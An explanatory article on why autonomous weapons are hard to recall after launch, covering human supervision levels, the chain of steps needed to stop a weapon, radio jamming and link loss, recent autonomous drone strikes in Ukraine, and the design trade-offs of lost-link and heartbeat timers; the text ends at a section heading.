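# Why autonomous weapons can be hard to recall once deployed

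## What it takes to recall a weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense adopted nearly the same wording in a 2012 directive, but such weapons are older than the directive. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes one in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It was CAPTOR, a deep-water mine of 1979 that could detect a hostile submarine by sonar and release a torpedo at it with no further human decision. (The directive leaves mines out of its scope, so officially CAPTOR does not count.)

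Recalling a weapon means ending its mission with an order given after launch, whether the weapon then returns, stands down or destroys itself. Someone may need to do this because the weapon has started attacking the wrong things or because the situation has changed. Many weapons cannot receive such an order. Even when a weapon can, the order may fail to arrive or arrive too late.

### Who can intervene

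How much a person can still do after launch depends on how person and machine share control. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), also written for CNAS, describes three arrangements. In semi-autonomous operation, with a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task, then waits for a person to approve each engagement, meaning one attack on one target. In supervised operation, with a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can abort. The US Navy's Aegis ship defences have such a mode, and by Scharre's count at least 30 countries had comparable defensive systems in 2016. In fully autonomous operation, with the human "out of the loop", nobody can observe the weapon and intervene in time.

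A "semi-autonomous" weapon cannot necessarily be recalled. The 2012 directive also used that label for any weapon that attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator selected beforehand. A homing missile qualifies because an operator chose its target, even though nobody can call it back.

The level of human supervision can also change while a weapon is in use. Scharre gives the example of a household thermostat, which runs fully autonomously while its owner is out. If it is connected to the owner's phone, it becomes supervised, but only while the owner is looking and can change the setting remotely. Similarly, Hall (2017) notes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that the autonomy of military systems may vary as they go in and out of contact with their operators. A drone that takes off under supervision can become unsupervised when it loses contact, without any change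 to its software.

### The stop chain

Stopping a weapon from a distance takes six steps, in this order:

1. Somebody notices that the weapon is attacking, or is about to attack, the wrong thing.
2. Somebody with the authority to do so decides to stop it.
3. An operator sends the order over the link, the channel that carries orders to the weapon and reports back from it.
4. The weapon receives the order and accepts it as genuine.
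5. The weapon's software obeys the order.
6. The order takes effect physically: the weapon turns away, its firing circuit goes dead, or it destroys itself.

The time to stop, counted from the start of the fault until the weapon can no longer attack, is the sum of the delays:

time to stop = t(notice) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(accept) + t(obey) + t(take effect)

If any one step never happens, the recall is never completed. For example, if the weapon's receiver is dead, it can't be recalled no matter how quickly the crew reacts. The weapon then continues until it runs out of ammunition or fuel, or reaches a limit that its designers built in.

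Scharre quotes an account of a successful abort. In April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E launched an AGM-130 at a suspected radar site in Serbia. An officer in the aircraft steers this weapon remotely, using the picture from an infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. This was close to the best possible case for an abort, because the officer was already watching the live picture and had his hands on the controls. Autonomous weapons are attractive to militaries largely because they don't need an operator to watch or steer them.

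Noticing that something is wrong is often the slow part of recalling a weapon. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators surrounded by instruments took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another had stuck open. Scharre uses the accident to show how a complex machine can baffle a trained crew. These times probably overstate the delay for weapons, because they measure how long it took to diagnose a fault, and an operator can abort an attack on suspicion alone. But the operator still needs a reason to be suspicious. If a weapon strikes something it has misidentified as an enemy radar and reports a success, the report gives the operator no such reason.

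A fault can keep running long after people notice it. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how new software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began placing runaway orders in 2012. The problem was apparent immediately, but the developers had built no way to switch the program off, and engineers took 45 minutes to halt it. By then it had executed four million trades and lost the firm a net $460 million.

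A recall can be unreliable even when each of its steps is fairly reliable. Suppose that each of the six steps works 95 times in 100, independently of the others. All six then work about 74 times in 100 (0.95 to the sixth power), so roughly one recall in four fails. The 95 per cent is an invented figure, and the steps may not be independent. The link that should carry the order often also carries the picture an operator would need to notice the fault. An enemy who jams that link, drowning the signal in stronger radio noise, breaks both steps together.

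Work told Scharre that if a swarm of robotic weapons began to behave unexpectedly, the people in charge "would just shut it down". Scharre counters that the swarm might be out of communication, or that the fault might prevent the weapons from accepting the command. Bradford Tousley, then an office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave him a better reason for calm. Tousley said that trading software does its harm in milliseconds, whereas missiles, ships and aircraft have to cross physical space. Scharre largely agrees and expects accidents with physical weapons to unfold over minutes and hours. That gives people some time to notice and decide, but the time doesn't help if the weapon can't receive their command.

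### The runaway gun

*Army of None* compares a weapon that has escaped this chain to a runaway gun. A machine gun normally fires for as long as the gunner holds the trigger. When the gunner lets go, a small metal part called the sear springs into place and blocks the moving rod inside. If the sear is too worn, the gun keeps firing until the ammunition is gone. The gunner can only stop it sooner by breaking the links of the ammunition belt, and must keep the muzzle pointed somewhere safe in the meantime.

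Scharre, a former infantryman, heard of one such accident at his outpost in Afghanistan. A soldier had tried to take apart a light machine gun without unloading it, and the sear came out with the pistol grip. The gun fired across the far wall until someone broke the ammunition belt, but nobody died. In 2007, a South African anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned on a firing range and killed nine soldiers, although an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Scharre attributes the accident to a probable mechanical fault and to bad luck in where the barrel swung, though press reports blamed a rampaging robot.

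Scharre acknowledges that the comparison with a runaway gun understates the danger in one respect, because the gun fires wherever it points, while a failing autonomous weapon would aim. People also notice immediately that a machine gun is still firing, but an autonomous weapon may give no comparable sign that something is wrong. *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021), an opinion piece by a human rights specialist in Common Dreams, adds that the weapon need not be defective. Software that works as designed can still produce terrible results on a large scale. For example, a neural network built for hospitals in Pittsburgh identified asthma as something that lowers the risk from pneumonia. This medical example is little evidence of how often weapons would fail in this way, but it shows a kind of error that no fault light would reveal.

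An Aegis crew lives aboard the ship that carries the missiles and can prevent a launch by cutting the power with hardware switches. The same piece therefore goes too far when it claims that autonomous weapons by definition lack the gunner's safeguard of breaking the belt. Because the crew can reach the switches, it doesn't have to rely on sending an order and having the weapon receive it, which are the steps most likely to fail. Operators hundreds of miles from a weapon do have to rely on those steps.

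### Measuring the damage

Scharre measures the stakes by damage potential, which is the damage a failing system could do before a person can take corrective action. For a single weapon, he says this depends on the hazard of the task (a 2,000-pound bomb against a taser), the time between failure and correction, the speed of the attacks, the amount of ammunition aboard, and the weapon's geographic reach. He would then add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in operation, since identical software tends to carry identical flaws.

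Scharre gives no formula, but the core of his list can be reduced to one. If a weapon carries M shots, attacks r times a minute and takes T minutes to stop, the number of wrong attacks is at most the smaller of M and r × T. A drone with eight missiles that attacks once every two minutes could make up to two wrong attacks if it takes four minutes to stop, and up to eight if its link is dead. A human operator who can stop the weapon can limit the number of wrong attacks but may not prevent the first, and Scharre does not claim otherwise. In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two separate incidents, although each battery had human operators at the controls.

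This measures only the size of a failure, not its likelihood, and a weapon that almost never fails might do less harm over a war than a more failure-prone one under close supervision. Scharre replies that nobody knows the likelihood well enough to rely on it. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. When the probability is that uncertain, it is reasonable to start by asking how bad a failure could get before anyone can stop it, though the answer cannot settle whether a weapon is worth having.

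### The objection from shells and missiles

Armies have long used weapons that they cannot recall, such as artillery shells. "Fire and forget" missiles and torpedoes also leave human control on release, and as CNAS (2015) pointed out, this is not new. If a commander may lawfully and sensibly fire these weapons, it is hard to see why the lack of a recall should count specially against autonomous ones.

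Work points out that American forces have used weapons that complete an attack by themselves since May 1943, when the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo first homed in on German submarines. He calls a blanket requirement that humans be able to abort every attack neither realistic nor desirable. The CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition finds and attacks one vehicle within seconds. Approving or aborting every attack would take 40 operators, who would have almost no time to act. Work also warns that the requirement might drive commanders back to unguided weapons. Half the American bombs dropped over Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets. If a bomb cannot be recalled, it is plainly better for it to hit what its crew aimed at than to miss by half a mile.

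All of this is true of the weapons Work describes, and Scharre concedes in *Army of None* that fire-and-forget missiles cannot be recalled. How far this also applies to weapons that search for targets depends on how long the weapon searches, over what area, how many attacks it can make, and whether a person chose the target before launch.

| Weapon | Time spent searching | Area searched | Attacks | Target chosen before launch? |
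|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | None | None; it lands near its aim point | One | Yes |
| Homing torpedo (Fido) | At most one run | Water within range of its hydrophones | One | Yes |
| Loitering munition (Harpy) | More than 2.5 hours | A wide area around suspected radar sites | One | No, only the type of target |
| Reusable armed drone, fully autonomous | 8 to 24 hours | Potentially along thousands of miles of flight | As many as its weapons allow | No |

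The Harpy in the table is a munition that circles over an area until its seeker finds a radar, then dives into it. The figures for it and for the drone are Scharre's, and the drone was hypothetical when he wrote. He compares the Harpy with the HARM, a conventional anti-radar missile. Suppose both have the same flawed seeker, which mistakes some civilian object for an enemy radar. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position its operator knew or suspected, and the flaw matters only if such an object is in its narrow field of view during the flight. The Harpy has more than 30 times as long to come across one. Its operator can stop launching Harpies but may have no way to recall those already in the air.

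Search time and search area tend to grow together. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s, as Work describes it, flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. That area is roughly a circle whose radius is the ship's speed multiplied by the time elapsed, so doubling the time quadruples the area. LOCAAS, a small munition designed to hunt missile launchers across a box of 62 square miles, passed its tests but never entered service, because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. This history comes from Work, the objection's strongest advocate, and it counts against extending the objection to weapons that search widely.

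The number of attacks matters less by itself. The CBU-105 can make 40, far more than most drones, but they all fall within seconds on an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, around vehicles that a person has already picked out. The reusable drone can also make many attacks, but it searches for a long time and no person has chosen its targets, so a single flaw can produce one wrong strike after another. If a human must approve each target, the same aircraft with the same fuel and missiles is far less dangerous, because an operator who refuses a target loses only the chance to fire. Scharre rates the damage potential of this version as close to the HARM's.

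So the objection holds for the shell, the torpedo and most homing missiles. The decision to fire comes so soon before the effect, and determines so much of it, that a recall would add little. The Harpy is a harder case, because it can destroy only one wrong target but has hours to find it. The autonomous drone differs from a shell on all four counts.

Work's own position allows for recall. He accepts that autonomous weapons carry a higher risk of unintended attacks than semi-autonomous ones, and he relies on limits in space and time that people authorise beforehand. But he also proposes that commanders must act if they obtain evidence that a weapon is not operating as expected. A commander who fires a shell gets that evidence after the explosion and can only stop firing more, but if the weapon is a drone with 20 hours of fuel left, the commander could still act in time, provided the order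 gets through.

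## How the link to a weapon is lost or left out

An order gets through only if the operator's signal is strong enough at the weapon's receiver to stand out from everything else on the same frequency. In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a weapon ten times farther away receives a hundredth of the power.

The ground can also block the link. Drone links generally need a clear line between the two antennas, and over flat ground the curve of the earth limits that line to about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. An operator whose antenna is 2 metres high can reach a drone flying at 50 metres from about 35 km away. Once the drone has dived to 1 metre, the limit is about 10 km, and hills or houses shorten it further. A link can therefore fail in the last seconds of an attack because the drone is descending.

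Links are harder to maintain underwater. A few centimetres of seawater absorb the radio frequencies that drones use. Very low frequencies reach a vessel tens of metres down but carry little information. Sound travels farther, but at about 1,500 metres a second, so an order to an underwater weapon 10 km away takes nearly seven seconds to arrive.

Operators control weapons behind hills or over the horizon by passing the signal through a relay, such as a satellite or a second drone. NV's *Russian forces link Gerbera and Molniya drones in new strike tactic* reports that in July 2026 the Ukrainian military documented, for the first time, a Russian operator controlling a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, through another drone. If the enemy shoots down a relay, every weapon that depends on it loses its link. The relay's owner can also cut the link. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own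 target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. The troops then relied more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals, so losing any single drone matters less.

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, often one that imitates a navigation satellite's signal. False navigation signals do not interfere with the link directly, but they cause the weapon to miscalculate its position. It may then fly out of range or behind a hill while the operator's map shows it somewhere else. An enemy might also forge the operator's commands, including an order to stop.

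Some weapons keep radio silence on purpose, because any transmission helps an enemy find the weapon or its operator. Such a weapon could still be recalled if it kept a receiver switched on, since a receiver emits almost nothing. But the operator would have to decide whether to recall it without any information from the weapon, and sending the order would reveal the transmitter's position.

The link carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator, so an operator who loses it completely can neither recall the drone nor see whether it is heading for a tank or a bus. The drone's next action depends on how its designers programmed it to respond to a lost link.

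### How a weak jammer beats a strong link

Jamming works because the jammer can usually get closer to the weapon than the operator can. In free space, the ratio of the jammer's power to the operator's power at the weapon's receiver is:

J/S = (P_J × G_J) / (P_S × G_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

Here P is transmitter power, G is how strongly the transmitting antenna concentrates that power towards the weapon, and d is the distance to the weapon. The subscript J stands for the jammer and S for the operator's signal. The formula assumes that the jammer covers the operator's channel and that the weapon's antenna receives equally well from both directions.

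Suppose the two transmitters have equal power and equal antennas, and that the operator is 10 km from the drone while the jammer is 1 km from it. Because the jammer is ten times closer, its signal arrives 10 squared, or 100, times as strong. This is a difference of 20 decibels (dB), since every 10 dB is a factor of ten. To match the jammer, the operator would need a transmitter 100 times as powerful, which would also be much easier to locate.

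If the jammer is beside the target, the ratio worsens as the drone approaches. It is about 1,100 to one (30 dB) at 300 metres from the jammer and 10,000 to one (40 dB) at 100 metres. An abort command is then least likely to get through just before impact, when the operator would have the clearest view of what the drone is about to hit.

The video travels the other way, from the drone to the operator's receiver. A jammer beside the target is about as far from that receiver as the drone is, so their signals arrive at similar strength. The jammer may therefore block the operator's orders while the video still gets through, leaving the operator to watch a mistake without being able to stop it.

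Operators often lose the video feed too. Qubit's *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében*, a Hungarian article on autonomous weapons, describes operators whose video turned to static a few hundred metres from the target. The drones flew on, then crashed or wandered until their batteries ran out. Their low height probably contributed to the signal loss, along with the jamming. In 2023, 40 to 60 per cent of attacks by Ukrainian pilots flying by onboard camera hit their targets in favourable conditions. By mid-2024, the hit rate in heavily jammed sectors had fallen below 20 to 30 per cent. These figures are two years old, but the drop is why both armies began to change how they control drones.

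### From better radios to no radio

An early remedy was frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver jump between channels in a sequence that the enemy does not know. A jammer that can't predict the next channel has to spread its power over all of them. With 100 equal channels, each gets a hundredth of the jammer's power, which cancels the 20 dB advantage in the example above. But a stronger or closer jammer can still overwhelm the signal, and then the operator can neither steer the weapon nor recall it.

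A drone controlled through fibre-optic cable is immune to radio jamming because commands and video travel through a thin glass fibre that it unwinds behind it. Russia began using such drones in the spring of 2024, with cables of up to 20 km, according to Qubit. In UNITED24 Media's *Five Shaheds Had One Mission*, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert said there was still no effective countermeasure to them. Of the responses to jamming, this is the best for recall, since the pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at any moment unless the fibre snaps.

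The fibre-optic cable linking a drone to its operator can cost up to $500, according to Qubit, which is sometimes more than the drone itself. The cable's weight also reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry. Ukrainian units have followed fibres back to Russian drone bases and destroyed the bases with rockets.

Last-mile autonomy is cheaper. An operator finds and selects a target, and software then steers the drone for the final stretch, even if the link fails. One Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, starts at $150, according to Hindustan Times, and its maker claims it raises hit rates two to five times. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In the ministry's tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without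 the pilot touching the controls.

With last-mile autonomy, a drone continues to its target even if jamming cuts its link to the pilot. At an assumed 100 km/h, it covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. A pilot who sees a mistake in that time can intervene only if the link still holds and the software allows it. Salon describes a Ukrainian drone that struck a probable Russian tank in November 2025 after losing contact with its operator. A person had chosen that target, and the time without control was short, so the loss of recall resembles that of a homing missile.

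Removing the operator link entirely is a much bigger step. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine-learning features generally still needed some communication with an operator. The Molniya shows how quickly that changed. It normally flies by radio control, but Kohanets reported in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that some could also lock on to targets automatically. On 3 July 2026, Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* relayed a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister on radio technology. He said that Russia was now using large numbers of an autonomous Molniya, and that drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, no longer offered protection.

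Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a version of a Russian drone that carries a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Software handles the navigation, the search and the final attack. Without an antenna, the drone can't receive an order to stop. After launch, only the defenders can stop it, and in July Ukrainian crews brought one down with interceptor drones for the first time.

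The number of these drones flying is unclear. Beskrestnov said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas of all kinds every month. That is hard to reconcile with Euromaidan Press's figure of up to 10 launches a day around Zaporizhzhia, even allowing for the length of the front. Salon found no reliable count of drones with autonomous functions and judged them a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used.

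### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a drone of this kind killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The fullest account is a *New York Times* investigation, published on 24 August, that drew on Ukrainian military officials, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out its findings point by point.

The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. On the approach, the drone's software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. Hindustan Times adds that it hit the side of a block of flats and blew up close to people who had taken shelter there. Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting,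 died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

The investigators had several reasons to think no pilot was involved. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. They also contained small computers, Nvidia Jetson Orin modules. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so specialists could read its contents. The specialists found terrain images, which would let the drone check its course against the ground below, and code that specified what it should attack.

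This evidence has limits. The investigators belong to one side of the war. Officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

The missing antennas alone would prove little about who chose the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route, so the case for autonomous targeting rests on the code. Even people who accept that evidence disagree about what to call the result. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, regards the strike as the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though Rzeczpospolita presents her judgment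 as conditional on the findings holding up. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that it showed a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting", because people selected the petrol station and the software selected only the final aim point.

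Much of this disagreement depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. If it was the station, the drone resembles a homing missile whose crew chose the target before launch. If it was the tank, the operators chose only a place and a category of object, and the software picked the tank. The reported code fits this second reading better, but McAuliffe is right that the drone had far less freedom than a weapon that roams a whole district.

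Recall was impossible on either reading. The drone would have taken more than eight minutes to fly 14 km at an assumed 100 km/h, so there was time for an order if it had been able to receive one. But the operators probably would not have sent one. They had aimed at a petrol station in a city, and nothing in the published accounts suggests they would have wanted to call off the attack. A pilot with a live picture might have steered around the building, but might then have hit the propane tanks. The strike is good evidence that armies now use weapons they cannot recall, but much weaker evidence that recall would have saved these three people.

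### The V2U and the test near Bakhmut

Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the first known use of the V2U to February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence believed the drone could search for and select targets by itself, using an Nvidia module and stored terrain images. An operator could also fly it by hand over a mobile phone connection. It carried a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, so any attempt by Russia to recall it would have depended on a Ukrainian phone network.

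According to McAuliffe, variants that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had external communications equipment. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat, based on the missing equipment, the onboard computer and the drones' observed behaviour. According to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Beskrestnov had seen the same combination of camera and computer only on the V2U before it appeared on the Molniya. He believes Russia used the V2U to train its neural network.

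An attack in May 2025 shows why an operator might want to intervene. According to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk after apparently detecting vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. Long War Journal suggests that either the software could not reliably tell military from civilian targets, or its developers had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because soldiers on both sides use them. A recall might have helped in the first case, but in the second the weapon would have been doing what its developers intended. Nobody outside the Russian programme knows which explanation is right, and the account of how the drones chose their targets comes from one expert.

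In a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, the operators deliberately gave up the link. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "you cannot see the video, nothing" and that the drone will kill everything it sees. His company has not repeated the trial.

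If this account is accurate, the operators' only control was choosing the area before launch. Even if they changed their minds, they could not have spared anyone who wandered into that area or tried to surrender there. But the evidence for it is thin. McAuliffe notes that reports of pre-programming raise doubts about whether the drones selected their targets independently, and a drone maker has a commercial interest in making dramatic claims about his product.

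Silence also makes such claims hard to check, because there may be no video or operator's log afterwards, as Small Wars Journal points out. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that when drones fly without a link in jammed areas, verifying what they saw or targeted is impossible. That is too strong, because investigators recovered a readable module in the Zaporizhzhia case. But a future module could be encrypted, or destroyed before anyone can read it. The Molniya that Ukraine shot down in July had a separate circuit to blow it up when someone opened its top cover. The side that launched the drones may learn even less, since it usually can't collect the wreckage, and it could launch the next wave without knowing that the last one had gone wrong.

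### Where autonomy and recall can coexist

These cases support the common claim that militaries most want autonomy where recall is least possible. The claim is largely correct for cheap attack drones on a heavily jammed front. Jamming makes a piloted drone useless, which creates demand for one that needs no pilot. The jamming would also block a stop order. Removing the radio has the added benefit of hiding the drone and its operator.

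Jamming doesn't force an army to give up the link to a weapon. In Ukraine, fibre-optic drones fly into jamming with a person in control until impact. A Molniya drone flying without an operator killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, and according to Beskrestnov, Russia is already testing a fibre-optic version that would put an operator back in control. But jamming does make the link more expensive to keep, and armies may decide that it isn't worth the expense.

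The claim also fails when a weapon is autonomous because it has to act quickly. A ship's missile defences may need to fire automatically because an incoming missile leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot. But the crew of a ship with the Aegis defence system can turn it off using power switches within reach, so they don't need a radio link that an enemy could jam.

In other cases the link works, but the operator's attention is limited. In October 2026 the US Air Force said that the pilot of an F-22 fighter had given high-level directives to an uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A, whose software carried them out in flight. The link between the two aircraft stays open, but the pilot needs the software because nobody can fly both at once. In January, Chinese state television showed a single soldier controlling more than 200 drones, a claim that Hindustan Times says nobody has independently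 verified. Even with a perfect link, a soldier who gave each drone one second of attention would need more than three minutes to check them all, so noticing a fault could be harder than sending the order to stop.

An operator can send a stop order much more slowly than steering commands, which can make it harder to jam. Suppose, using invented rates, that steering takes 10,000 bits a second and the operator sends a stop order at 10. At the same transmitter power, each bit of the stop order lasts a thousand times longer and carries a thousand times as much energy. A receiver designed to add up that energy gains 30 dB against the jammer, more than the jammer's 20 dB advantage in the earlier example. A stop order could therefore get through where steering commands could not, at least until the drone came within about 300 metres of the jammer. The operator would still need some reason to send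 the order, and a drone built without a receiver, like the autonomous Molniya, could not be stopped this way.

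## What a weapon does when its link goes silent

Designers have to settle before launch what a weapon will do if its operator's signal stops arriving. Their usual answer, the lost-link procedure, is a short algorithm:

1. The operator's station sends a brief signal, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, for example once a second.
2. The weapon has a timer that restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives.
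3. If the timer reaches a set limit, the weapon's software starts a programmed action.

Armed forces seldom publish their settings for a lost link, but makers of civilian drones do. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page from the drone maker's manual, gives a default limit of 60 seconds without a link, after which the aircraft flies back and lands. The user can instead have it circle, land where it is, shut off its controllers or ignore the loss. DroneUp, a delivery company, describes a limit of five seconds. Its drone keeps flying home even if the link comes back, unless the operator intervenes.

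An aircraft whose link fails "becomes autonomous until the link is re-established", according to *UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization*, a George Mason University project. "Autonomous" here refers only to flight. A remotely piloted drone can fly itself home with its missiles unused, because only a person can fire them. The software in an autonomous weapon can also attack, so designers need one rule for where the weapon goes while the link is down and another for whether it keeps firing.

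### What each response risks

| Programmed action | Risk if the machine is armed |
|---|---|
| Continue the mission | It may attack the wrong targets while nobody can intervene |
| Circle and wait | It may attack from the circle unless the software also holds its fire, and it eventually runs out of fuel |
| Return to base | It carries live weapons over its own side's troops and towns, and an enemy can follow it |
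| Land immediately | Enemy soldiers or civilians may reach a live weapon before its owners do |
| Destroy itself | Debris may hit people below, the mechanism may fail, and a brief outage can cost the owner the whole weapon |

Returning is usually the best choice for a large reusable drone. A cheap attack drone often cannot land safely, so its designers can only choose between letting it continue and making it crash or explode somewhere less harmful.

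The best response to a lost link can also change during a flight. Under another DroneUp procedure, a drone that loses its control station on the way home keeps going. If it is on the way out, it waits above the delivery point until its battery runs low. A weapon with the same rule would hover over its target area with a live warhead, which is tolerable only if the software also prevents it from firing.

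A weapon needs working navigation to return, but navigation may fail at the same time as the link. Lamprecht warns in *Dual Loss of Navigation Systems and Link* that a drone that loses both at once immediately starts to land, cannot hold its position as it descends, and may injure someone. If an enemy jammed both signals, a weapon programmed this way could come down near the jammer.

### Stopping or continuing by default

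A weapon stops by default if it must keep receiving regular signals, called heartbeats, to continue attacking. A dead man's handle works the same way on a train, which keeps moving only while the driver holds the handle. A weapon that keeps attacking until it receives an order to stop continues by default.

Stopping by default removes the biggest weakness in the stop chain. If the link fails, the weapon will stop when the timer runs out, even if nobody has noticed a fault or sent an order. An operator who notices a fault can switch off the heartbeat and wait for the weapon to stop. The procedure could still fail if the weapon's software doesn't run the timer correctly or doesn't stop the weapon when time runs out.

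This default gives no protection while the link is working and nobody has noticed a problem. Each heartbeat restarts the timer, so the weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets. If the operator's station sends heartbeats automatically, they confirm only that the radio works. A stricter design could require a person to press a button every few minutes, but a tired operator overseeing many weapons might press it without checking.

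### How long the timer should run

A short timer stops a faulty weapon sooner, but it also ends missions because of harmless interruptions. The following numbers are invented to show the size of this trade-off. Suppose that a weapon has 20 outages during a sortie (one mission flight), and that they last 2 minutes on average. Suppose also that their lengths are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones rare. The chance that a single outage lasts longer than T minutes is then e^(−T/2), and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is:

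share of sorties aborted = 1 − (1 − e^(−T/2))^20

| Timer limit | Chance that one outage exceeds it | Sorties aborted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 61% | Nearly all |
| 5 minutes | 8.2% | 82% |
| 10 minutes | 0.67% | 13% |
| 15 minutes | 0.055% | About 1% |

If outages last 2 minutes on average, a weapon that aborts after 5 minutes without a link would abort about four sorties in five. Raising the limit to 15 minutes almost eliminates these aborts, but it also lets a faulty weapon whose link has died keep attacking for 15 minutes. At one attack every two minutes, that allows about seven wrong attacks, compared with about two under the 5-minute limit.

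Two timers would ease the trade-off. Suppose the weapon holds its fire after 1 minute without contact but goes home only after 15. It would still abort about 1 per cent of sorties, and a faulty weapon would have one minute to attack after losing its link. However, the weapon would spend about 24 minutes of an average sortie holding its fire. An army might accept that for a drone that patrols for 20 hours, but not for one that has to hit a moving column within half an hour.

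A lost-link timer may be useless on a short flight. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia probably took only about eight minutes to fly in from the front line, so even if it had carried a receiver and a 15-minute timer, it would have exploded before the timer ran out. These timers therefore matter most for weapons that stay in the air for hours.

### Why an enemy would jam a weapon that stops

If an enemy knows that a weapon goes home after five minutes without a signal, the enemy can defeat it by jamming its link for five minutes. One jammer may turn back every weapon within its range. If a weapon lands when its link fails, the enemy may capture it.

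Partial jamming can also cause weapons to abort. In the example above, if interference doubles the average outage to 4 minutes, the 15-minute timer aborts 38 per cent of sorties instead of 1 per cent. Designers would have to double the limit to 30 minutes to bring the rate back to about 1 per cent, but a faulty weapon could then attack for twice as long.

A predictable lost-link procedure makes a drone safer in civilian airspace but more vulnerable in war. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* argues for standard procedures because makers and operators each use their own, which makes it harder for air traffic controllers to predict where a drone will go. In the United States, a drone that loses its link can broadcast the code 7400. Under the rule *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, controllers who see the code look up the drone's procedure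 and clear the way for it. An enemy could use the same information, since a weapon that always flies the same route home is easy to ambush.

If a weapon continues its mission by default when it loses its link, the enemy gains nothing from jamming the link, because jamming no longer changes what the weapon does. This is a strong military argument for continuing by default, and it explains much of the appeal of last-mile autonomy. But the jamming also prevents the operator from correcting the weapon's mistakes.

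A heartbeat is harder to jam than steering commands because the operator can send it as slowly as a stop order. For example, a 100-bit code to prove that the heartbeat is genuine takes ten seconds to send at 10 bits a second, which is fast enough for a weapon that stops after five minutes without a heartbeat. A jammer that is close enough would still block it, so an army that wants its weapons to stop by default in a jammed area has to accept that some will turn back unnecessarily.

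### When the procedure itself fails

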